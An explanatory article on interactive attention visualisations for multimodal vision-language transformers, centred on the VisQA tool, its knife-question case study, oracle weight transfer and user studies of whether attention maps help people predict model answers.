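# Interactive displays of attention between words and image regions in multimodal transformers

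## How a multimodal transformer links words to image regions

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. It can, for instance, answer a question about the image, a task called visual question answering (VQA). These models are transformers, neural networks built around an operation called attention, which computes how strongly each word draws on every other word and on every piece of the image. These strengths are numbers between 0 and 1, so a program can overlay them on the image. A user can then select the word "knife" and see which regions are highlighted.

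The interactive tool *VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) links question words to boxes around objects. Two later interactive tools from Intel Labs and its partners, *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) and *LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024), colour small square patches of the image instead. The conclusions a person can draw from the colours depend on how the model computes the attention values and what it then does with them.

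### Turning a question and a picture into tokens

A transformer works on a list of vectors, one for each token, or piece of input. A tokenizer splits the question into words or fragments of words, and a learned table supplies a vector for each. In LXMERT, an influential VQA model from Tan and Bansal (2019), each vector has 768 entries and also encodes the word's position in the sentence. LXMERT also starts the question with a token that doesn't represent a word. This token's vector collects information from the rest of the input, and the model predicts the answer from that vector at the end.

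To turn an image into tokens, LXMERT first runs a separate object detector and keeps exactly 36 objects per picture, however full or empty the scene is. For each object, the detector supplies a bounding box (the four coordinates of a rectangle) and 2,048 numbers describing its appearance. LXMERT projects the two to a common length and averages them to form one image token. This suits a display well because every image token comes with an outline and a label. But the detector also limits which parts of the image a word can attend to, because an object it misses has no token. Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues pointed out in *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* that detectors often mislabel or miss the object a question is about.

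Later models dropped the detector and divided the image into a grid of patches. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) examines LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model whose grid has 576 patches. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a small adapter network converts that vector into one the language model can take as input. Every patch becomes a token, including those that show only wall or sky. The patches have no object labels, so the user has to judge which ones show the knife.

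An image token can cover more than one patch. Qwen3-VL merges each 2×2 block of patch features into a single token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 averages 4,096 patches of 14×14 pixels down to 256 tokens. Each token therefore covers a square of 56×56 pixels. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists five caps on the number of image tokens, from 70 to 1,120. With a cap of 70, a knife on a crowded table may well share a token with the plate beside it.

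### Queries, keys and values

The attention formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, key and value. It then compares one token's query with another token's key to calculate how much of the second token's value to pass to the first.

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

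Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by its square root keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. For a single token $i$ the formula comes apart into three steps:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$$

The scores $s_{ij}$ measure the match, softmax turns them into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to 1, and the output $y_i$ is the weighted sum of the values. The attention map is the table of all the weights for one input, with one row for each token that draws information.

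Suppose the word "knife" has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three image tokens that show a knife, a fork and a plate. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so a display would shade the knife darkest.

Softmax responds only to differences between scores, though. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 would give exactly the same three weights, even though every match is now terrible. And since the row has to sum to 1, the word hands out its full unit of weight over a picture with no knife in it. (Some image tokens, known as attention sinks, collect a lot of weight whatever the word is.)

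The values can upset the ranking as well. Give the three objects value vectors of different lengths:

| Image token | Score | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Fork | 1 | 0.24 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Plate | 0 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 |

The fork now adds the longest vector to the sum, although its attention weight is little more than a third of the knife's. A map of the weights alone would not show this.

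A token with a large attention weight can contribute little if its value vector is short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this effect in BERT, a text-only transformer, by multiplying each weight by the length of the transformed value vector it applies to. Punctuation and BERT's artificial separator token had very large weights but contributed little. For the separator, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so short vectors largely cancelled the large weights. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), and across all tokens the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean. So raw weights mislead most about a few special tokens, at least in BERT. Raw weights can also understate a token's contribution. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, another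 text-only model, tokens with low weights can have much longer value vectors. The same arithmetic applies when the values come from image tokens.

### Heads and layers

A transformer layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer, arguing that a single head would average away patterns that separate heads can keep apart. Each head produces its own map, so getting a single number for the model's attention to an object requires choosing one head or combining several.

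Each layer adds its output to a token's existing vector and passes the sum to the next layer, so after one layer the token for "knife" already contains some information from other tokens. Jaunet and colleagues likewise note that heads close to the output build on all the attention before them. When a word in a late layer puts 0.6 of its attention weight on an image token, the display marks the image region that token originally represented, though the token may by then also contain information from any other tokens it could draw on.

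Image tokens already contain information from other parts of the image when they reach the language model, because every patch draws on all the others in the vision encoder. Neo and colleagues tested how far this information spreads by replacing selected image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with an average token and counting how often the model lost an object it had identified correctly before. Replacing the tokens at the object's own position, about 13 of them, removed the object from 33% of image descriptions. Also replacing the immediately neighbouring tokens, for about 33 in all, raised this to 72%. On direct questions such as "What is on the bed?", the share rose from 33% to 87%. Part of the increase comes from replacing more tokens, but replacing 40 random ones did less damage.

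So an image token's position is still a decent but imprecise guide to its content when it enters the language model. The researchers used simple pictures with fewer than four annotated objects, and position may be a less precise guide in crowded scenes. It also becomes less reliable in later layers. Some models add further visual information inside the language model in a way that attention maps don't show. Qwen3-VL, for example, takes features from three depths of its vision encoder and adds them directly to the image tokens in the first three layers of its language model.

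### Three architectures

LXMERT processes text and image in separate streams. Nine layers process only words, five process only objects, and then five cross-modal layers connect the two streams. Each cross-modal layer compares the words' queries with the objects' keys and, separately, the objects' queries with the words' keys. It then applies self-attention within each stream. The small copy of LXMERT in VisQA, with four heads per layer, has 136 attention maps for every question, but words attend to objects in only 20 of them. In those 20, a word's weights over the objects sum to 1 because the row contains only objects.

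A joint-stream model combines words and patches in one sequence, and every token attends to every other in every layer. VL-InterpreT displays a model of this type, KD-VLP. Aflalo and colleagues split its attention map into four blocks: text attending to text, text to image, image to text, and image to image. Each row still sums to 1, but across words and patches together. One word may have 0.9 of its weight on the image and another 0.02, yet a heatmap that scales its colours to the largest value in view will look equally vivid for both.

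Most current VLMs are decoders, which are language models that generate text from left to right. They receive the image tokens as part of their input. A causal mask sets the score $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ whenever token $j$ comes after token $i$, and softmax turns $-\infty$ into a weight of zero, so no token can attend to later tokens.

The order of the input therefore matters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Seeing is Understanding* that most of these models place the image before the question, so the image tokens stay the same whatever the user asks. Image tokens can draw on a fixed system message if one comes before them, but they can't draw on the question, even though the question's words can draw on the image. The mask also applies within the image. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) notes that later patches can draw on earlier ones but not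 the reverse, although a picture has no natural order. When Wang and colleagues changed the mask to let image tokens draw on the question, scores on 12 benchmarks rose by 6.2% on average, which suggests that the usual restriction hurts performance.

Some decoders use a different mask or token order. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a model with no mask between the image and the question, so each can attend to the other. Gemma 4 12B places text before the image, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026). With that order, the image tokens can attend to the question, but the question's words cannot attend to the image, so a user who selected "knife" in the question would see only zeros over the image. Only the words of the answer, which come after both, can attend to both.

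A decoder predicts its next word from the last token in the list, so the row for "knife" may be the wrong one to inspect, even when the image comes first. Neo and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and found that the model moves object information to that last position in its middle and late layers.

Separate cross-modal layers are still in use. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with a 48-layer decoder in which text attends to the image through only 12 cross-attention layers, while the other 36 process text alone.

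Other recent models have layers with no attention weights. In Qwen3.5, most layers replace softmax attention with a running summary of fixed size, as *TokenGate* (2026) explains, so those layers have no weights to display. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) counts eight layers of ordinary attention in the 4B version, with 16 heads each. Attention displays may still be useful for this model, because text appears to get image information mainly through these eight layers. *Just MLPs* (2026) stopped image information from entering the summary in all 24 of the other layers, with limited effect on the model's scores. The scores fell substantially when it stopped text from drawing on image tokens in only two of the ordinary layers.

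### Names for the two directions

In text-to-image attention, a text token supplies the query and image tokens supply the keys and values, so the text token receives information from the image. Image-to-text attention is the reverse. Some published tools use the two names the other way around.

| Source | Its name for a word drawing on image tokens |
|---|---|
| Tan and Bansal (LXMERT) | "language to vision" |
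| Jaunet and colleagues (VisQA) | "vision-to-language" |
| Aflalo and colleagues (VL-InterpreT) | "vision-to-language", and "image-to-text" in the menu |
| Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (LVLM-Interpret) | "Image-to-Query" and "Query-to-Image" |

The conventions clash because one follows the query, from the word to the image region it draws on, while the other follows the information, from the image into the word. LVLM-Interpret's two names refer to two views of the same weights. In one, the user selects words and sees patches, and in the other, the user selects patches and sees words. VL-InterpreT's written definition of "language-to-vision" describes text depending on image tokens in one sentence but takes the query from an image patch in the next. It is safer to check which token supplies the query than to rely on the label.

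### Three questions for an attention display

If the display shows most of the attention weight for the word "knife" on the image region containing the knife, that establishes where the weight lies for one head in one layer.

An attention map does not show whether the model's output depends on a given weight. Testing that requires changing the weights or removing the tokens and running the model again. Kobayashi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of this kind on BERT, in which the separator token received very large weights but changing them did not affect the model's predictions.

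A reader has to look at the picture itself to check whether the model's answer is right. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5 a photograph and the question "Is the cricket bat under the batter's body?" The correct answer was no, but the model answered yes with a probability of 0.58. The total attention weight on the image peaked in the same layer that produced the wrong word.

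## VisQA and a question about a knife

A VQA model can often answer "yellow" to a question about the colour of a banana without using the photograph, because most bananas in its training data are yellow. Jaunet and colleagues built VisQA to help researchers tell such shortcuts from answers that depend on the image. The tool comes with about 1,500 questions from GQA, a dataset of photographs with automatically generated questions. VisQA's main examples use the small copy of LXMERT, whose vectors have 128 entries.

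One of the questions is "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?" The knife lies at the bottom, but the model answered yes. The developers used the display to form a hypothesis about object detection that might explain the mistake, then trained two more models to test it.

### A session with the tool

A VisQA session starts with a bar of pictures along the top of the screen. The first pictures are those whose questions tend to have unusual correct answers, since a model that relies on shortcuts should get those questions wrong. The user picks a picture and a question, and VisQA runs the model and lists its five most probable answers, along with how often each one is correct for similar questions.

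VisQA displays all 136 attention maps at once between the question and the answers, as small coloured rectangles arranged in the order the model computes them. The word-only layers have 36 maps, the object-only layers have 20 and the cross-modal layers have 80. A user looking for the knife needs only the 20 text-to-image maps among those 80.

Moving the mouse over a rectangle opens the full map as a matrix. In a text-to-image head, each row is a word and each column is a detected object. In every head, the cells run from beige for a weight of 0 to brown for a weight of 1. Hovering over a cell draws the object's bounding box on the photograph, with the detector's label. When the user clicks the cell, VisQA shrinks and fades every head in which that word and object have a weight below a threshold, so the user can find a particular word-to-object association without opening the matrices one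 at a time.

A side panel plots how concentrated the selected head's attention is across all 1,500 questions and marks the current question with a red line. It also breaks the figures down by the type of operation a question requires, so the user can check whether the head is behaving unusually.

VisQA lets the user prune attention heads, which replaces their weights with uniform ones, and then press "ask" to run the model again. In a pruned text-to-image head with 36 objects, every weight becomes 1/36, so each word receives the average of all the objects' values. If the answer changes, the model depended on how the pruned heads distributed their weight, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because another head may supply the same information.

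The user can also type new questions. For one picture, the model correctly answered "mirror" to "Is this a mirror or a sofa". When the developers asked "Is there a mirror in this image?", it answered no. "Mirror" is the correct answer to the first question in 85% of cases in GQA, so Jaunet and colleagues suspected that the model had relied on that frequency. This test didn't require an attention map.

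Finally, VisQA can subtract the maps for one question from the maps for another. The developers compared "Is the train blue?" with "Is the train red?" and found an image-to-text head that linked the box around a blue train to "blue" but not to "red". The comparison makes sense only if the questions differ by just a few words, because otherwise the rows and columns don't line up.

### Computing a k-number

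The colour of each rectangle comes from the k-number, the share of tokens needed to reach 90% of a row's attention. To compute it, sort the weights in the row from largest to smallest, add them up until the sum reaches 0.9, and divide the number of weights used by the length of the row:

$$k_i=\frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{m:\ \sum_{r=1}^{m}\alpha_{i(r)}\ge 0.9\Big\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the row and $\alpha_{i(r)}$ is the $r$-th largest weight.

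Suppose the row for "knife" covers 36 objects. The three largest weights are 0.70, 0.15 and 0.06, and the other 33 objects share the remaining 0.09. The first two weights add up to 0.85 and the third brings the sum to 0.91, so it takes three of the 36 objects to reach 0.90, for a k-number of about 8%. If all the weights were equal, it would take 33 objects, for a k-number of about 92%.

VisQA sorts the values into bands with limits at 12%, 25%, 50% and 99%. The narrow bands for low values make focused heads stand out.

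The tool combines the k-numbers of a map's many rows into one, and the user chooses whether it takes the minimum, the median or the maximum. If "knife" has a sharply focused row but most other words spread their attention evenly, the median will be high and the rectangle will look uninteresting, whereas the minimum would reveal the focused row.

The bands also apply differently to the two directions of attention. The knife question has 13 tokens, counting the question mark and the two special tokens at its ends. An object that divides its attention evenly between two of them has a k-number of 15%, which is outside the lowest band, but a word can divide its attention evenly among four of 36 objects and still be in that band, with a k-number of 11%.

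The papers are inconsistent in places about whether a high or low k-number means focused attention. Kervadec and colleagues define a low k-number as focused attention in their text, but a figure caption in the same paper describes focused heads as having a high k-number.

### The missing knife

The model gave "yes" a probability of more than 95%. The answer statistics in VisQA didn't support the obvious explanation, that the model had taken a shortcut. For questions of this kind, "no" is correct 67% of the time and "yes" only 33%, so a model that simply guessed the most common answer would have correctly answered "no".

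The developers next displayed the detector's bounding boxes. They found no suitable box or label for the knife, so the model had no proper image token for the object the question was about.

They then searched the text-to-image heads for any sign that the model had linked the word "knife" to the right part of the picture. One head spread the word's attention over many objects, mostly fruit, and none of the others looked more promising.

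The fruit adds little to the explanation, even though it is the most striking thing in the display. The detected objects didn't include a knife, so the attention weight for the word "knife" had to go to something else. Weight on the fruit doesn't mean the model mistook it for a knife.

This case and similar ones led Jaunet and colleagues to hypothesize that poor object detection is one of the main obstacles to correct reasoning in these models. They could have formed that hypothesis from the bounding boxes and the wrong answer alone.

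The hypothesis can mean two things, which call for different remedies. If the detector misses the knife, the question is unanswerable, whatever the model has learned. But a detector that often misses objects during training could also lead the model to guess from answer frequency, because guessing would work more reliably than combining words with objects. Kervadec and colleagues, whose team overlaps with VisQA's, argue for both versions. The knife is an awkward example of the second, because the model gave the less frequent answer.

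### A model with perfect sight

To test the hypothesis outside the tool, the researchers trained a model of the same design, which they call an oracle, on objects that human annotators had marked in the photographs. The oracle receives the annotated boxes and an exact code for each object's class, in place of the detector's boxes and appearance vectors used by the standard model. It receives every annotated object, so the input doesn't indicate which ones matter for the question.

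They compared the two models on questions with rare correct answers, using the GQA-OOD benchmark from *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020). The benchmark defines rarity within a group of similar questions. For roses, red is a common answer and blue a rare one, but blue is common for violets. A model that relies on how often answers occur should do badly on questions about blue roses.

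On the rarest answers, the oracle was right about 80% of the time and the standard model about 20%. These figures come from the extreme end of Kervadec and colleagues' plot of accuracy against answer frequency. The standard model scores 47.5% on the benchmark's broader set of rare answers, so the 20% doesn't represent its accuracy on unusual questions in general.

Kervadec and colleagues found that the detector located the objects a question requires about equally often for rare answers (75.8%) and frequent ones (77.1%). An object counted as located if a detected box overlapped the annotated one by at least half, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Detection difficulty therefore doesn't seem to explain why the standard model was much less accurate on rare answers. The result fits the idea that the model falls back on common answers when it can't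 find an object, which works well only when the common answer is correct.

The oracle also got the knife question right, and VisQA displayed a head in which attention from the word "knife" went to the annotated knife. Jaunet and colleagues call this reassuring but point out that a correct association doesn't guarantee correct reasoning.

The oracle's advantage probably overstates what a better detector could achieve. GQA's questions were generated with the help of human annotations of the scenes, so the oracle's input uses much the same vocabulary as the questions, an advantage that no detector working from pixels would have.

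The result also doesn't separate the two versions of the hypothesis, because the oracle had perfect objects both in training and at test time. In another experiment that helps separate them, the researchers gave a model with oracle weights the classes that the detector predicted, without any retraining, and it scored 58.8% on GQA's validation questions. An oracle with human annotations scored 91.5%, and a standard model trained on the detector's output scored 61.7%. The oracle therefore loses its entire lead over the standard model when it is given the detector's classes, whatever it has learned about reasoning.

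### Attention heads across the whole dataset

One question can't show how a model usually works, so Kervadec and colleagues computed k-numbers for every head over a large sample of GQA questions. They found that some heads in the oracle nearly always focus on a few tokens, some nearly always spread their attention evenly, and others switch between the two depending on the question. They call this third kind "bimorph".

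The two-mode heads appeared mostly in the oracle. *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in Visual Question Answering?*, a poster by Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues on the same work, describes the standard model's heads as mostly uniform.

Whether the heads focused or spread their attention varied with the type of question. GQA labels each question with the operations it requires, such as filtering objects by colour or verifying a size, and the researchers used 54 of these labels. The oracle's heads focused their attention for most questions that ask the model to choose between two options, and spread it evenly for questions about general properties of a scene, such as the weather. In the third cross-modal layer, three of the four two-mode heads focused for questions about choosing a colour, and the fourth spread its attention.

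To compare the models as a whole, the researchers described each question by 80 numbers, one median k-number for each head in the cross-modal layers. They then used t-SNE, which draws each list of numbers as a point on a plane and tries to keep similar lists close together. Questions with related operations formed clusters for the oracle but were much more mixed up for the standard model.

These are correlations between the shape of attention and the type of question. To test which heads the oracle depends on, Kervadec and colleagues pruned all heads of one type at a time and measured accuracy on GQA's validation questions. The head counts below follow from the model's layers.

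| Pruned heads | Number of heads | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91.5% | – |
| Words attending to words | 56 | 37.9% | 53.6 |
| Objects attending to objects | 40 | 91.4% | 0.1 |
| Words attending to objects (text-to-image) | 20 | 52.8% | 38.7 |
| Objects attending to words (image-to-text) | 20 | 68.1% | 23.4 |

The researchers conclude that the oracle does most of its reasoning in the word tokens, which collect information from the objects through text-to-image attention. They suggest this is partly because the model predicts its answer from the special token at the start of the question.

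They write that pruning the image-to-text heads "hardly" affects the model, but the last row of the table shows accuracy falling from 91.5% to 68.1%. Either the number or the description is wrong, and both are the same in the preprint and the published conference version.

The conclusion stands if the figure is a misprint. If the figure is correct, the objects' tokens also need information from the question, and the model loses about a quarter of its accuracy without it. K-numbers would then also be a poor guide to which heads can be pruned. The researchers had found that most image-to-text heads spread their attention almost evenly, so replacing their weights with uniform ones should change very little. A median over many questions could hide the cases in which such a head focuses its attention. Either way, text-to-image attention matters more than image-to-text attention.

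The researchers also pruned increasing numbers of cross-modal heads at random. The oracle's accuracy on filtering and choosing questions held up until they had pruned many heads, but its accuracy on verifying questions and on those with a logical "and" dropped early. In the standard model, the drop in accuracy showed no relation to the type of question. These results support their view that the oracle's heads are specialised. They are stronger evidence than the clusters because the researchers changed the model and observed its answers.

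More recent work has found specialised heads in larger models by other means. *Head pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) ranked the heads of text-generating models, some of which also take images, by their relevance to a chosen concept. Editing as few as 1% of the heads was enough to suppress or strengthen the concept in the output. HeadVis, an interactive tool for language models from Anthropic (2026), revives the idea of viewing a head across a whole dataset.

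The k-number has a basic limitation, though, which Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge. It measures how attention is spread, not what it falls on. A head that puts 95% of the weight of "knife" on a knife has the same k-number as one that puts 95% on a melon. The dataset-wide analysis shows that the oracle's attention is more varied and depends more on the question, but it doesn't count how often either model links a word to the right object. We therefore can't tell from it whether the fruit in the knife example was typical.

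### Transferring the oracle's weights

The oracle can't be used in practice, because new photographs don't come with human annotations. Kervadec and colleagues therefore tried to transfer what it had learned to a model that works with a detector. They used the trained oracle's weights as the starting point for the new model, except in the object-only layers, which started from random values because the new model's visual input has a different form. They then trained the new model on GQA with the detector's output.

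This experiment addresses the second version of the hypothesis. The new model receives the same imperfect input as the standard one at test time, so any improvement must come from the better conditions early in training.

The researchers ran the comparison with and without large-scale pretraining. In pretraining, a model is first trained on simpler tasks, such as filling in hidden words and judging whether a sentence matches a picture, using about 9 million image-sentence pairs.

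| Training | GQA-OOD, rare answers | GQA-OOD, frequent answers | GQA overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.9% | 49.5% | 52.4% |
| Weight transfer | 48.5% | 55.5% | 56.8% |
| Pretraining | 47.5% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| Weight transfer and pretraining | 48.3% | 55.2% | 57.8% |

The transfer raised accuracy on rare answers by 5.6 points without pretraining but only 0.8 points with it, so transfer and pretraining seem to provide largely the same benefit. On VQAv2, a dataset with questions written by people, the transfer added 0.5 points to a pretrained model. The results come without error margins, so differences this small are hard to interpret.

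The transfer doesn't need the millions of extra images and sentences used in pretraining, and it achieves about as much. But it does need human annotations of every object in the training pictures.

These numbers don't fully support two of the paper's claims. Kervadec and colleagues write that pretraining alone doesn't improve accuracy on rare answers, but in their table it rises from 42.9% to 47.5%. They also conclude that the gains are particularly high for rare answers, and take this as a sign that the model has learned to reason instead of exploiting frequencies. Without pretraining, however, transfer raised accuracy by 6.0 points on frequent answers and 5.6 on rare ones. The transferred model is more accurate on both, but the gap between them is about as wide as before.

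Poor detection clearly makes these models much less accurate when they answer a question, but the evidence that it also stops them from learning to reason is much weaker. A better start in training recovered only a few points, and less than one point on rare answers when the model had been pretrained. Kervadec and colleagues write on their poster that shortcuts are "in part" due to uncertain vision, which fits the results better than the paper's description of uncertain vision as the dominating factor.

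A follow-up, *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA* (2021), adds another training signal at each stage. The signal comes from the small program that GQA provides for every question, which lists the operations that lead to the answer and the objects they apply to. The programs refer to annotated objects, which the detector may have boxed differently or missed, so the method matches annotated objects to detected ones by how much their boxes overlap. This mismatch caused the first model's problem with the knife, and it also interferes with the new method.

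### The knife handles

Jaunet and colleagues loaded a transferred model into VisQA and asked it the knife question again, and this time the answer was no. In one text-to-image head, the word "knife" attended to two boxes that the detector had labelled "handle", both belonging to the knife. The developers concluded that the model had adapted to the missing object by using its available parts.

The bounding boxes show that the detector found handles, and the attention maps suggest that only one of the models attended to them, which the boxes alone could not show. Both models worked with a detector's output, so the first model presumably had the same handles available and attended to fruit anyway. This weakens the developers' earlier claim that the model couldn't give a coherent answer without a knife box, because the detector had kept some usable evidence even though it missed the knife as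 a whole object.

A second example from Kervadec and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The question was whether a fork was to the left or right of a bowl, and the detector had boxed the fork but labelled it a knife. The oracle attended to the fork, the transferred model did so less strongly, and the standard model did not. A transferred model can overcome a wrong label because it receives the object's appearance vector as input, not the label. The label in the display is only the detector's best guess, and a user who trusted the labels alone would have read this attention as a mistake.

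There are reasons to be cautious about the attention to the handles. Heads have no fixed order, so the head that links words to objects in one model may be in a different position in another. The developers therefore searched all the heads in the layer, which also makes a chance match more likely. If the largest weight in each of four heads fell at random on one of 36 boxes, at least one head would land on one of the two handles about 20% of the time. Strong weights on both handles would be less likely to occur by chance. The correct answer is also weak evidence, since "no" is right for two thirds of such questions.

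The models in the comparison are also more alike than their attention maps make them look. In an earlier version of their paper, Jaunet and colleagues label the transferred model as pretrained, and the model that attended to fruit was pretrained as well. Their overall GQA scores differ by 1 point. With scores this close, a contrast as strong as attending to fruit rather than handles can't be typical of many questions if it decides the answer.

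It is less certain how much VisQA contributed to the idea of transferring weights. Jaunet and colleagues credit the tool with the insight that a model with perfect sight learns less biased ways of reasoning, and comparing k-numbers gave them a picture of what they hoped to transfer. But the accuracy gap between the oracle and the standard model would have been reason enough to try the transfer. They also toned down their claim between versions of the paper. In the earlier abstract, they wrote that the collaboration behind VisQA had a "direct impact" on the design and training of a model. In the later one, they wrote that it led to a better understanding of bias, which eventually had such an impact.

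The best hypothesis from the attention maps is still that the handles influenced the answer. A VisQA user could test it by pruning the head that links "knife" to the handles and asking the question again. Another test would be to remove the two handle boxes from the input and see whether the answer goes back to yes. Jaunet and colleagues report neither test for this question.

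## What six experts inferred with VisQA

The people who explained the knife answer had built both VisQA and the models. Jaunet and colleagues therefore recruited six experts to test whether outsiders could read the display too. The experts had experience building deep neural networks but had not worked on the project. They used VisQA to predict how the transferred model would behave.

### The experts' predictions

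Each expert joined a remote session of about two hours, which began with a step-by-step demonstration of how to analyse attention maps. The expert then worked through six image-question pairs in a version of VisQA that hid the model's output. For each pair, the expert predicted whether the model would answer correctly, what it would answer, and whether it would reason correctly or exploit a bias in the dataset. The experts explained their thinking aloud and, at the end, answered questions about the tool.

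Jaunet (2022), in *Deep Learning Interpretability with Visual Analytics*, lists the scores of each expert as fractions. They correspond to these numbers of correct judgements out of six:

| Expert | Right or wrong | Exact answer | Bias or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total of 36 | 27 (75%) | 22 (61%) | 27 (75%) |

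(The thesis gives the first expert a score of 0.6 in the first column, which isn't possible with six judgements. Four out of six fits the reported average of 75%.)

The researchers balanced the pairs between the model's successes and failures, so guessing would get about half of the first column right. If the 36 judgements were independent, guessing would produce 27 or more correct ones only about 0.2% of the time. But all six experts judged the same six pairs. If one picture contains an obvious clue, all six are likely to get that pair right, so their judgements are much weaker evidence than 36 judgements on 36 different pairs.

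The study also had no group that worked without attention maps. The experts could see the photograph, the question and the detector's boxes, and these alone can suggest that the model will fail. In one of the six pairs, the detector had missed the object the question was about. We therefore can't tell how much of the 75% is due to the attention maps.

The score that guessing would get on the exact answers is unclear. At least two of the questions were yes-or-no questions, and on those, an expert who has judged whether the model is right can work out its answer from that judgment.

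The choice of pairs may also have made the task easier. The developers balanced the pairs partly by whether the model had seemed to them, when they used VisQA, to be exploiting a bias. Pairs in which they had already found something to interpret may be easier to interpret than most.

### Scoring the judgements about bias

No one can directly observe whether a model has reasoned, so Jaunet and colleagues use a proxy. They count an answer as biased when it is wrong and among the 20% most frequent answers to that kind of question, and the correct answer is among the 20% least frequent.

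Under this rule, a correct answer never counts as biased, even when a model answers "yellow" for a photograph of a yellow banana without using the image. VisQA is meant to expose exactly this kind of shortcut.

The rule also changes the score an expert could get without any insight. Jaunet and colleagues compare the experts' 75% accuracy with a chance level of 50%. Suppose that three of the six pairs had rare correct answers, as a balanced selection implies. The model got at least one of those three right (the question about shorts, discussed below), so at most two pairs could count as biased. An expert who answered "reasoning" every time would be right on at least four of the six pairs, or 67%. Six experts doing this would make at least 24 correct judgements, compared with the 27 made in the study.

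The scoring may have been simpler. Jaunet and colleagues wrote in an earlier draft that they compared the question's rarity with the answer's correctness, but the final paper mentions only rarity. If they used rarity alone, guessing would score 50%, but the label would describe the question rather than how the model answered it.

### Predicting a model with and without explanations

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports the comparison that the VisQA study lacks. The researchers recruited 280 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to predict the behaviour of a 2016 VQA model that predates the transformer. The model picked from 1,000 possible answers and computed attention over both the image and the words of the question.

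Each worker saw a single question, such as "What time is it?", with 100 different images. Some predicted whether the model would be right, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 images, some workers received feedback after every prediction. Nobody received feedback on the other 50, which were the test.

| Judgement | Best fixed guess | Workers without feedback | Workers with feedback | VisQA experts |
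|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model be right? | 58.3% | 62.7% | 75.8% | 75% |
| What will it answer? | 31.4% | 21.3% | 51.1% | 61% |

The workers in this table saw no explanations. The best fixed guess is to answer "correct" every time in the first row, and to give the model's most common answer to the given question in the second.

Other groups saw one of three explanations: the model's confidence in its top five answers, its attention over the image and the words, or a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. Fifty practice examples helped workers predict the model, but none of the explanations made a statistically significant difference, whether workers saw them with feedback, without feedback, or only during practice.

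Jaunet and colleagues describe their results as similar to those of people who saw attention maps in this study, and cite scores of about 75% and 51%. Those scores match those of the workers who received feedback but no attention map. Jaunet and colleagues called the study "a negative result" in the earlier draft but dropped that description from the final version.

This doesn't mean VisQA's maps are useless. The people, models and questions all differed, as Jaunet and colleagues partly acknowledge. The workers also saw one combined map, whereas the experts could search through 136 separate ones. The scores for exact answers are especially hard to compare because the workers had to choose from 1,000 answers, and the researchers had deliberately paired questions with random images, most of them unrelated to the questions.

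The negative result has its own weakness, a small sample. According to an earlier report on the experiment, *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), only two workers took each combination of question, task and explanation. With seven questions, that makes 14 people per explanation and task, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. However, workers who saw explanations did slightly worse at predicting exact answers. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

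They also gave a shorter version of the first task to two researchers, without feedback. The one who worked on VQA scored 80%, and the one who worked on computer vision more generally scored 60%. Two results are only anecdotal evidence, but the first suggests that someone who knows such models well could reach VisQA's 75% without attention maps.

More recent studies are better designed. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a study of explanations from VLMs, separate groups of participants saw different information on screen while judging a model's answers to a balanced set of 100 questions from each of two datasets. The researchers counted how often participants believed a wrong answer separately from how often they rejected a right one. VisQA's 75% combines these two errors, although believing a wrong answer usually does more harm.

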